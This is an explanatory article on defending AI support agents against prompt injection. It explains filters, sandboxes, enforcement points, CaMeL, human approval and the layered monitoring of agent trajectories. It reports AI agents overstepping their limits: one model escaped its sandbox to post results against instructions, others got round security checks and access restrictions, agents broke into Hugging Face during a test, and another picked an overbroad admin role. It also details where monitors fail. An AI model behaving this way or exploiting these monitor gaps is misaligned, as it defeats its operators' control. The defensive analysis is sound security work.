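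By OpenAI's figures, its models resist direct prompt injections, which come from the user, much better than indirect ones, which sit in material that a tool returns. Support agents mostly face indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's August 2026 update. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

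The three GPT-5.6 models rank in the opposite order on another test, so a retailer deciding between Sol and Luna would choose differently depending on which test it used. The Opus 5 card also gives results from a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan, government AI institutes and other developers. It measures how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The rate was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, which had done best in OpenAI's tests. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0%.

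Developers also report their results differently. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. OpenAI gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic gave attack success rates for several kinds of task.

An outside tester can at least run the same test on many models. Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeping the attacks private so that they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its own public tests and controls what it publishes, though it also runs private evaluations for AI developers.

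Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own servers. A retailer might do this to keep customer data in-house, but it would then have no developer running safeguards on its behalf. A guardrail that works with any model is most valuable to deployers like this.

### Why filtering cannot remove the problem

The best-known objection to relying on filters comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025 it published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by a technical director who signs as David C. The post starts with SQL injection, an older attack that security teams know how to prevent.

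In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field meant for ordinary text, such as a search box, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. This works because databases process commands and data differently, so the fix has a boundary to enforce.

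David C argues that a language model has no boundary between instructions and data. It reads both its instructions and the ticket as tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token from all of them. Detection, training and marking are attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't make, and no list of forbidden phrases can be complete. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. He recommends that organisations reduce both its likelihood and its impact, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

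His description of how models work is hard to dispute, but what it implies about the limits of filtering is less certain, because a guardrail is a separate program and could in principle be more accurate than the model it protects. Still, the support agent example shows why even a very good filter would struggle. A ticket that says "send the receipt to my new email address" is an instruction in untrusted text, and the agent should follow it if the account's owner wrote it. So besides detecting instructions, the filter has to work out whether this person is entitled to this action, and it often can't tell from the wording of the ticket.

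The main counterevidence is the zero result in Anthropic's browser test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic headline, but it also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. OpenAI made that admission in December 2025 while strengthening its browser agent, and eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company expected the threat to persist.

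Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.3%, by the common statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. This estimate assumes future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the defences.

David C recommends marking untrusted text and acknowledges that products can reduce the risk of prompt injection. He warns about vendors who claim they can "stop" it, but he doesn't reject screening.

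### What a lower rate is worth

Supporters of guardrails can accept all of this and still want the filter. Suppose attackers send the retailer 1,000 injected tickets in a year and the agent would obey 3% of them, or 30. If a filter catches 90% of attacks and works equally well on those 30, the agent would obey only about three.

The value of this reduction depends on what one successful attack can do. If the agent can read only the record of the customer on the ticket, the filter cuts the loss from 30 exposed records to three. But if one success exposes the whole customer list, the retailer gains very little, because at a 0.3% chance per ticket, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is still about 95%. Screening therefore works best alongside controls that limit the damage, including designs that keep untrusted text from steering the agent's actions at all.

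A filter also produces warnings. David C notes that attackers will probably need to refine an attack before it works, and that their failed attempts can alert the defender. If a guardrail flags 20 similar tickets in an afternoon, the retailer can suspend the agent's email access before another arrives. Anthropic similarly notes that real attackers risk detection with each attempt, whereas its testers could make many attempts without consequences.

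Screening also produces false alarms. If the retailer receives 1,000 harmless tickets a day, a 5% false-positive rate sends 50 of them to a person. That may be acceptable for a team that used to answer all 1,000 by hand. At Llama Guard's 45.9% rate, people would have to review 459 tickets a day, leaving little reason to use the agent.

### Mature software for an unsolved problem

A guardrail can be a finished product even though prompt injection remains unsolved. Arcjet's guardrail has integrations with common frameworks, versioned policies that nobody can change unnoticed, and an audit record of each decision. These features help a company install, update and account for its software. But a detector that missed half of all attacks could have the same features, and the product announcement gives no error rates.

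Screening for prompt injections is similar to filtering spam. Companies have relied on spam filters for decades, even though spam still gets through because its senders keep changing it. People tolerate this because one unwanted advertisement does little harm. A missed injection is more serious when the agent that reads it can query a customer database and send email.

Experience from actual use doesn't settle the question yet. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the security non-profit OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, even though there have been few known incidents. The small number could mean that filters work, that few deployers have yet given agents much power, or that victims don't notice or report attacks. A guardrail vendor can promise the retailer that its filter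 will run 99.9% of the time, but it has no comparable basis for promising what share of next year's injections the filter will catch.

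## The case for limiting what agents can do

Even a good filter misses some attacks, so supporters of limits try to reduce the damage a successful attack can do. They assume that some ticket will eventually fool the model, and they want controls that still hold when it does. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar compares this with a change security teams made about a decade ago, when they stopped trying to keep out all malware and concentrated on containing it. The same limits also reduce the damage from honest mistakes.

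OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the retailer's support agent can query every customer and write to any address, its maximum completed effect is emailing the whole customer list to a stranger. Good limits would reduce this to one email to one customer.

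### Sandboxes, networks and credentials

A sandbox restricts which files an agent's process can read or change and which programs it can start. The operating system or a container enforces these restrictions, so they still apply even if an injected instruction misleads the agent. McKerchar considers sandboxing the most advanced of the limits he reviews. Most harnesses include some version of it, but users often have to switch it on. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can enforce file and network rules in the kernel, but left this off by default when he wrote.

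He also calls the guarantee weak. Agents have escaped from sandboxes, sometimes because they couldn't finish a task inside. A sandbox also doesn't control how an agent uses the tools it has been given, so a sandboxed support agent could still leak the customer list through its mail tool.

Network limits block some of the other ways data can leave. The support agent only needs to reach the model provider, the database and the mail server. If the network blocks every other destination, a malicious ticket can't make the agent leak customer data by opening an outside web address with the data in it. This restriction causes the retailer very little trouble. It would hinder a research agent far more, because browsing unfamiliar sites is its job and someone would have to add every new source to the list of allowed destinations.

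Credentials determine what the agent can do at the destinations it may reach. OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived passwords or keys. Instead, when a ticket arrives, the retailer's systems would create a task token that records who started the work and what it covers. The harness would exchange this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one action, such as reading the record of the customer on the ticket. Anyone who stole that credential could read only that record, and only for a few minutes.

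McKerchar would also keep the credential away from the agent. A separate process would hold it, make the call in a fixed format and return only the result. The agent could choose the tool and fill in the details, but couldn't redirect the request. He found no single project that ships the complete design.

Short token lifetimes also matter in an emergency. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave a valid token with another service, and that cancelling the token doesn't stop work already under way. The retailer therefore has to be able to do both.

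### A policy check on one outgoing email

A policy enforcement point is a program between the agent and its tools that decides whether each proposed action may go ahead. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, explains that the retailer's standing instructions are no substitute because they can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it.

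Suppose the agent has drafted its reply to the customer who was charged twice.

1. The model writes a tool call that contains the recipient and the text. The harness sends it to the enforcement point instead of the mail server.
2. The enforcement point identifies the agent from its credential and the ticket from the task token. It ignores anything the model wrote about either.
3. It reads the target, here the recipient's address, and retrieves the address on file for the customer who opened the ticket.
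4. It applies the retailer's rules. A reply to the address on file may go, a reply to any other single address needs approval, and the agent may never write to several recipients at once.
5. It allows, holds or blocks the email. If it allows the email, it supplies the mail server's credential itself.
6. It records the proposal, the rule and the result.

If the kettle ticket hijacks the agent, the email to the outside account is held at step 4 for a person to review. The narrow database credential would also keep the agent from retrieving the list of 50 customers to send.

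The misdirected order history is harder to catch. The rule stops it only if the customer's identity comes from the ticketing system, for instance because Ann Lee was signed in when she wrote. If the enforcement point instead relies on the record the agent looked up, and the agent picked the wrong Ann Lee, the address will match that record and the email will go out. A rule about recipients also misses the reverse mistake, in which the right customer receives another customer's orders, and only the limit on the database prevents that.

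Assaraf says his company tests its enforcement point with injections, disguised commands and multi-step attempts to reach a forbidden result. It counts a test as passed only if the attempt had no external effect and the block left a complete record. The standard is sensible, but he gives no pass rates.

The check covers only the actions that go through it, and permission checks in the harness miss most of the routes that Toyoda and colleagues listed. If the support agent has a command line, it might be able to contact the mail server directly, so the enforcement point depends on the sandbox and the network rules to block that route.

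### Rules that consider the whole path

Some harm arises only from a combination of steps. An agent may need to read a customer's record and to email a courier, but if it sends the email after reading the record, it may give the courier personal data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that ordinary permissions cannot express a rule against this, because they don't depend on what the agent did earlier.

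They define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A policy function takes the agent's identity and registered details (A), its path so far (P), the action it proposes (s\*), and a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents (Σ). It returns the probability that the action would break the policy. The same inputs must give the same result so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

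One of their example policies scores an outgoing message by taking the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far and dividing it by the highest possible rating. Suppose the retailer rates data from 0 to 4, with a delivery status at 1 and a home address at 3. An email to the courier scores 0.25 if the agent has read only the delivery status and 0.75 if it has also read the address, even if the wording is identical. The retailer then sets thresholds for letting the email pass, pausing it to get approval or warn the agent, or blocking it and ending the task.

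The software can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has approved anything, instead of rereading the whole path each time. The shared record matters when a violation involves more than one agent. In the paper's example, a bank's advisory agent reads about a confidential deal and then delegates work to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they breach the barrier between the two departments.

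Scores from several policies combine into one, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the chance that the action breaks at least one policy if their risks are independent. Three policies that each return 0.2 give a combined score of about 0.49. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can therefore block an action that no single policy would have blocked. They recommend running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done.

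The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the authors work. The implementation's scores indicate severity and are not yet calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three in four such emails are violations. But according to the authors, most of the rules organisations need are simple thresholds, which don't depend on calibration. The retailer could require approval for any outside email once the agent has read a home address. It could not apply such a rule inside a script the agent writes and runs, because the script would count as one step.

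### The lethal trifecta

An organisation can also avoid dangerous paths by never giving one agent all the capabilities those paths require. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, named the combination that the Frontier Model Forum warns about: private data, untrusted content and outside communication. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails even if the model fully obeys the injected instruction.

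McKerchar describes the "Agents Rule of Two", which extends the idea beyond theft. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things outside itself.

The support agent has to read strangers' tickets, and without customer data it could answer only general questions. That leaves outside communication, which Willison considers the easiest of the three to restrict in most systems. Having the agent draft replies for employees to send would remove the capability. Letting it write only to the address on file, in line with the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion of approved recipients, would just narrow it. But if the agent's access is also limited to that customer's record, a hostile customer can get it to send him only his own data.

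At least one mainstream product now offers such a limit. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't stop prompt injections from reaching the model. Willison welcomed the fixed rules but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's security chief said the mode reduces functionality and suits people at elevated risk.

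### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to preserve more of the agent's usefulness by controlling what untrusted content can influence. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it extends his earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the contact address in a ticket and send a confirmation there.

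1. A privileged model sees the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the ticket, extracts the address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the ticket to a quarantined model, which extracts the address but has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the ticket keeps the ticket's label.
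4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the retailer's rules. The mail rule might accept an address from the customer database but hold one from a ticket for approval.

An injected line can't add a database query, because the model that writes the program never reads that line. It might trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, but the label would still show where the address came from, and the mail rule would hold the email. Separating the models without labelling the data would not stop the attacker from substituting an address.

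CaMeL fits the unattended support agent less well because the customer's request is itself untrusted. The program therefore has to be written before anyone knows what the customer wants. The request can select an existing branch of the program, such as a refund or a delivery query, but it can't create a new one.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) has since tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 harmless tasks and a set of injections, using 15 open-weight models, most of them small. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 without a defence. But the agents completed 24.9% of harmless tasks instead of 59.4%, and used 93,700 tokens per task instead of 28,000. Small models often failed to write a program that would run, and one failed 68% of the time.

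*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an adapted version of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the system completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. All three papers promote rival defences, but Xu and colleagues and *SecureClaw* both report that CaMeL completes fewer tasks in exchange for security.

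CaMeL reduces task success less for more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In a separate injection test, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded show that securing each agent separately doesn't fully secure the group.

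That average combines very different results for different models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. On this evidence, a retailer that adds CaMeL to a GPT-5.5 agent would see fewer tasks completed and no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work, and a structural guarantee is most valuable against attacks that nobody has tested. They also ran CaMeL without any of the rules in step 4, so their figures exclude the protection and inconvenience those rules would add.

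CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the complete program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible states and searches for any route that breaks a rule, such as one that issues a refund without first checking identity. If it finds one, it returns that route to the model, which rewrites the program. The map simplifies loops, so *CaMeLoT* may reject some safe programs.

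In the spring of 2026, McKerchar wrote that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed and that no mainstream harness had adopted it. He listed Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI among the harnesses without it. A retailer that wanted CaMeL then would have had to build on research code. Harnesses change quickly, so a buyer would need to check whether this is still true.

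### When human approval works

An approval step limits the agent as long as the agent can't give the approval itself. It works best for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy to judge from what is on the screen. An email to a new address qualifies if the reviewer sees the text, the proposed recipient and the address on file. McKerchar wants each approval to apply to one exact request, and ideally to be given with a passkey or on a separate device, so that the agent can't imitate or reuse it. He would require the same for changes to the agent's tools, credentials and network rules, since carelessly approving one of these changes affects every later ticket.

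Approving an agent's final step doesn't cover the earlier ones. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A reviewer can block a reply, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route.

Requiring human approval too often defeats the purpose. Assaraf says that requiring it for every action in a production system left agents nearly useless during incidents, because they couldn't do routine diagnosis. His company now lets agents read within an approved scope, checks reversible changes more closely, and requires human approval only for irreversible or far-reaching actions. The retailer's employees would need more than eight hours a day to spend 30 seconds on each of 1,000 daily replies. If only 2% of replies went to new addresses, reviewing just those would take ten minutes.

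People may also approve requests by habit. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who passively click through can create an "illusion of oversight". The best available number comes from an Anthropic study that Willison described in August 2026. During a session with 1,053 paid developers, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make human approval look bad, because it published the result while making an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. It says this reviewer would have blocked 89% of the same actions. Paid testers may also take less care than employees who handle their own company's data. And since every participant had the same experience, the study can't show whether repeated requests caused the lapse. Even so, the refusal rate is far too low for a retailer to assume that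 its own employees would do well. The retailer could test them by occasionally placing a fake misdirected email in the approval queue and counting how many reviewers reject it.

### Wrong rules, lost work and unforeseen harm

A fixed rule can contain a mistake. Willison has documented several products that had an approved destination outsiders could use to collect data, and Assaraf blames a configuration error for letting an agent under test reach real systems. Defenders of limits reply that an organisation can find and permanently fix such an error, as Salesforce did when it audited its list, whereas nobody can make a filter catch every future wording of an attack. This is a fair reply, but the error remains until someone notices it.

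Letting the agent's own model write the rules has produced poor results. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, in which the model drafts a permission policy for each request and ordinary software enforces it. On the same 15 models, 676 attacks still succeeded, and the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Their own system, CapLite, derives its rules from the tool descriptions and permits a change only if the user's request states exactly whom or what the change affects. With CapLite, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks.

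The most common complaint about limits is that they stop agents from doing useful work. McKerchar has seen pilot projects fail because the agents could do too little, and OpenAI warns that obstructive controls push employees towards less governed tools. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere openly accept this loss and propose agents that deliberately cannot solve arbitrary tasks. Such limits matter little for a support agent that answers from one database and writes to known customers, but they remove much of the value of a general research assistant.

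Rules also can't cover every harm. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that pays to renew an expiring subscription to a document-signing service. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The usual answer is to list what the task includes and hold everything else. The retailer can then describe the support agent's job without having to predict every way it could go wrong.

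These limits don't prevent harm from actions the agent is permitted to take. The agent could email the right customer at the right address and promise a refund that the retailer doesn't owe, and none of the limits described here would block the email. OpenAI suggests that a reviewing model can identify ambiguous cases like this and recommend escalation, but says such a check should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

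## The case for having models review agents' behaviour

If the support agent promised a refund the retailer didn't owe, a colleague who knew the refund policy and read the exchange would probably notice. Several AI developers argue that a second model can do this review. They also see review by a model as the best way to detect harm that builds up over many steps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. In one internal test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's own instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post there, where earlier models had given up. In another case, it got around a security check through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI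 paused access to the model and, before restoring it, added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session.

The support agent makes the same kind of mistake when a lookup fails and it tries customers with similar names. If searching for customers is part of its job, the retailer has to permit each step. A reviewer can only spot the mistake by reading the failed lookup, the guess and the reply together.

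People can do that for a few tickets but not for all of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly. OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. At one minute each, reviewing even ten million would take about 200 people working full-time for those five months.

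### What a trajectory reviewer reads and returns

A trajectory reviewer is usually an ordinary language model with special instructions. For the retailer's agent, it would work in four steps.

1. Software collects the trajectory, which includes the ticket, every tool call and its result, the reply, and the chain of thought if the developer provides it. It may also remove passwords and names that the reviewer doesn't need.
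2. The software adds a description of the agent's task and permissions, and a list of conduct to look for, such as disclosing a customer's details to somebody else.
3. The reviewer reads all of this and writes an assessment in a fixed format.
4. Ordinary software reads the assessment and files it, alerts a person or pauses the agent.

Snowflake, a data-platform company, has built a reviewer of this kind that returns a decision, the supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score. For the order history that went to the wrong Ann Lee, the reviewer might return "unauthorised disclosure", quote the two email addresses that don't match, and give a confidence of 0.9. That score can be read as a 90% probability only if somebody has checked the reviewer's scores against known cases.

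The retailer didn't have to anticipate this mistake or write a rule that joins two logs. But like the other controls, the reviewer needs data showing which Ann Lee wrote in, and it also needs the refund policy to detect an unjustified refund. In Snowflake's trial with authorised security testers, the first stage of review found risky activity by every tester, and the system raised no alerts once it accounted for what each was allowed to do.

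### How an activation probe works

When a model processes a sentence, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. A probe reads these numbers, called activations. They reflect what the model has extracted from the text so far, including information that may never appear in its output.

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many examples that people have labelled as, say, unauthorised or ordinary conduct, and save the activations from one layer. They then fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum comes out high for the unauthorised examples and low for the ordinary ones. In its simplest form, the probe's score is

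p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose there were only three activations, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, with weights of 0.5, 2 and 1 and a constant of −2. The total would be 0.1 + 3.0 − 0.4 − 2 = 0.7, and the score would be about 0.67. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the probe still adds almost no computation, because the agent's model has already computed the activations and the remaining arithmetic is trivial compared with running a language model.

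The probe gives a single score without an explanation, so a person or another system has to find out what happened. The probe also works with only one model, because the same position in another model's activations means something different. A retailer that rents its model can't attach a probe to it.

Probes may also miss kinds of misconduct that were not in their training examples. A probe trained on agents that misuse passwords, for instance, might not react to an agent that falsifies a test result. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

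### From a cheap screen to a person

Developers combine these tools in stages because thorough review is expensive. If a full review costs 10 cents, reviewing 100,000 trajectories costs $10,000. Using a nearly free screen to send only the most suspicious tenth to full review would cut the bill to about $1,000.

The saving comes with lower recall, because cases the screen lets through never reach the later stages. If the screen catches 95% of bad cases and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% overall. Developers therefore tune the screen to flag too much and use the later stages to remove the false alarms.

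OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, gives the most detailed design of this kind. It divides the work into four automated layers followed by a human response. The table draws on NDTV Profit's and Diario TI's descriptions of each layer.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The agent's internal states | A score that marks activity for review |
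| Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | A flag for suspected deception, unauthorised action or manipulation of a test |
| Investigative agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of its task | A reconstruction of what happened |
| Automated investigation | The transcript, network logs, system telemetry and earlier incidents | A decision on whether to alert a person |
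| Human responder | The evidence from the earlier stages | Containment, or a dismissed alert |

Besides rereading the conversation, the investigative agent can write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses two kinds because security and research teams have different needs. Security investigators look for incidents that someone has to stop, such as an agent that has left its sandbox, while alignment investigators look for conduct worth studying even if it does no immediate damage.

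The fourth layer, which OpenAI uses for its more sensitive work, adds evidence that the agent didn't write. The newer endpoint products do something similar when they compare an agent's account of what it did with the machine's records.

### What OpenAI's figures can't show

OpenAI's first account of its monitoring, in March 2026, covered only the single model that read finished sessions. Tarre reports that about 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately works towards hidden aims.

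The zero is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor works. If the monitor had missed 50 conversations in which agents schemed, OpenAI would have reported the same zero. The company acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

The 1,000 alerts don't measure how often agents misbehave either, because many came from OpenAI staff who were deliberately provoking bad behaviour to test the system. Tarre's report doesn't say how many of the remaining alerts were correct, so nobody can calculate the monitor's precision from it.

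OpenAI offered one indirect check on missed cases. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others that nobody had. This may overstate the monitor's recall, because employees' reports are not a random sample of all misconduct. Employees report what they notice, and conduct that is obvious to a busy programmer is probably obvious to a monitor too. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers that test easier in several respects than real use.

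Reading a random sample of unflagged trajectories by hand can show that misconduct isn't common, but ruling out a few serious cases would take far more reading than people can do. If reviewers read 1,000 trajectories and found nothing wrong, up to 0.3% of the rest could still be bad, by the same rule of thumb as for Anthropic's browser test. Out of ten million trajectories, that would be 30,000.

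The alerts were still useful. Tarre describes an agent that ran into an access restriction and tried several ways around it before it complied. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them. Similarly, if a reviewer flagged ten guessed customer matches in a week, the retailer could tell the agent to ask for an order number when a lookup fails, even without knowing how many guesses the reviewer had missed.

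By July, OpenAI had tested the newer trajectory monitor by recreating situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and that its staff judged all the missed cases to be of low severity. In one of those cases, the agent ran a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine if the command hadn't timed out. A stricter reviewer might have rated that as more severe. OpenAI also recreated only a small number of situations, and the model didn't always misbehave in the same way the second time.

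The October account describes monitoring extended to training runs, tests before release and some customers' use. It followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an internal security test. Outsiders know much more about how the new system is built than about how much it catches. OpenAI reported how quickly the system raises alerts, including in a replay of the July incident, but published no detection rates, according to Diario TI.

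OpenAI disclosed one comparison, in which monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors built on its sister models Terra and Luna. OpenAI attributes part of the difference to instructions it had optimised for Sol. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, tested the earlier version and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has since fixed.

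OpenAI doesn't treat monitoring as sufficient evidence that a model behaves well. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behaviour, and discusses where each falls short.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has published more about a reviewer inside its coding product than about company-wide monitoring. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that Anthropic uses the reviewer by default for all its own work with Claude Code, and describes three actions that the reviewer blocked. In one of them, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the account. These cases show that the reviewer can recognise real overreach. But Anthropic does not report how many internal actions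 the reviewer checked, or anything about the serious ones the reviewer let through, so this evidence is thinner than OpenAI's March figures.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that screen with activation probes first and pass suspicious cases on, at a small fraction of the cost of having a language model check everything. These systems look for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to produce content it should refuse. Developers have collected many examples of this kind of misuse but far fewer of agents that overreach while trying to help, so a probe's success against jailbreaks doesn't show that it would catch the support agent's mistakes.

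### Reviewers built into coding agents

Deployers whose agents write code can already use a model as a reviewer. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two of the best-known coding agents, used to need the user's approval before running a risky command. Both can now get that approval from a model instead. Because the model reviews the command before it runs, it can prevent harm, whereas OpenAI's March monitor could only report it afterwards.

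Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer designed mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes. A model first gives a quick yes or no to each action that ordinary rules haven't already settled, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it says to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer, so a false alarm leads to a retry rather than ending the task.

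The instructions tell the reviewer to assume that users have authorised only what they asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The reviewer should block this because the job may belong to someone else. The agent that picked the wrong Ann Lee made the same kind of guess.

Anthropic's reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds tool results to keep most injected instructions away from the reviewer. A separate filter checks those results for injections before the agent reads them. Anthropic calls this filter a probe but doesn't specify whether it reads activations. But without the tool results, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found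 a job number in a database or made it up. That would be a serious gap for the support agent, because the reviewer wouldn't see the customer record that the lookup returned.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a different design for Codex. The reviewer reads a shortened transcript that includes tool results, and it can look up missing facts, but it doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Reading tool results gives it more information about where a value came from, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. It examines only requests to go beyond what the sandbox allows, so its usefulness depends on how well the sandbox's limits are set.

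*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agents carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox and asked permission for the other 720. Without a reviewing model, people would have had to answer all 720 requests. The model approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

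### How many actions these reviewers miss

Both companies publish error rates, which few vendors of agent monitoring do.

| Reviewer | Test material | Bad actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach | 83% | |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented data leaks | 94.3% | |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls | | 0.4% |
| Auto-review | Invented cases of overreach | 90.3% | |
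| Auto-review | Invented prompt injections | 99.3% | |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |

Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number". It is the most informative figure here because the agents were doing real work. But that is only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also exclude overreach that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

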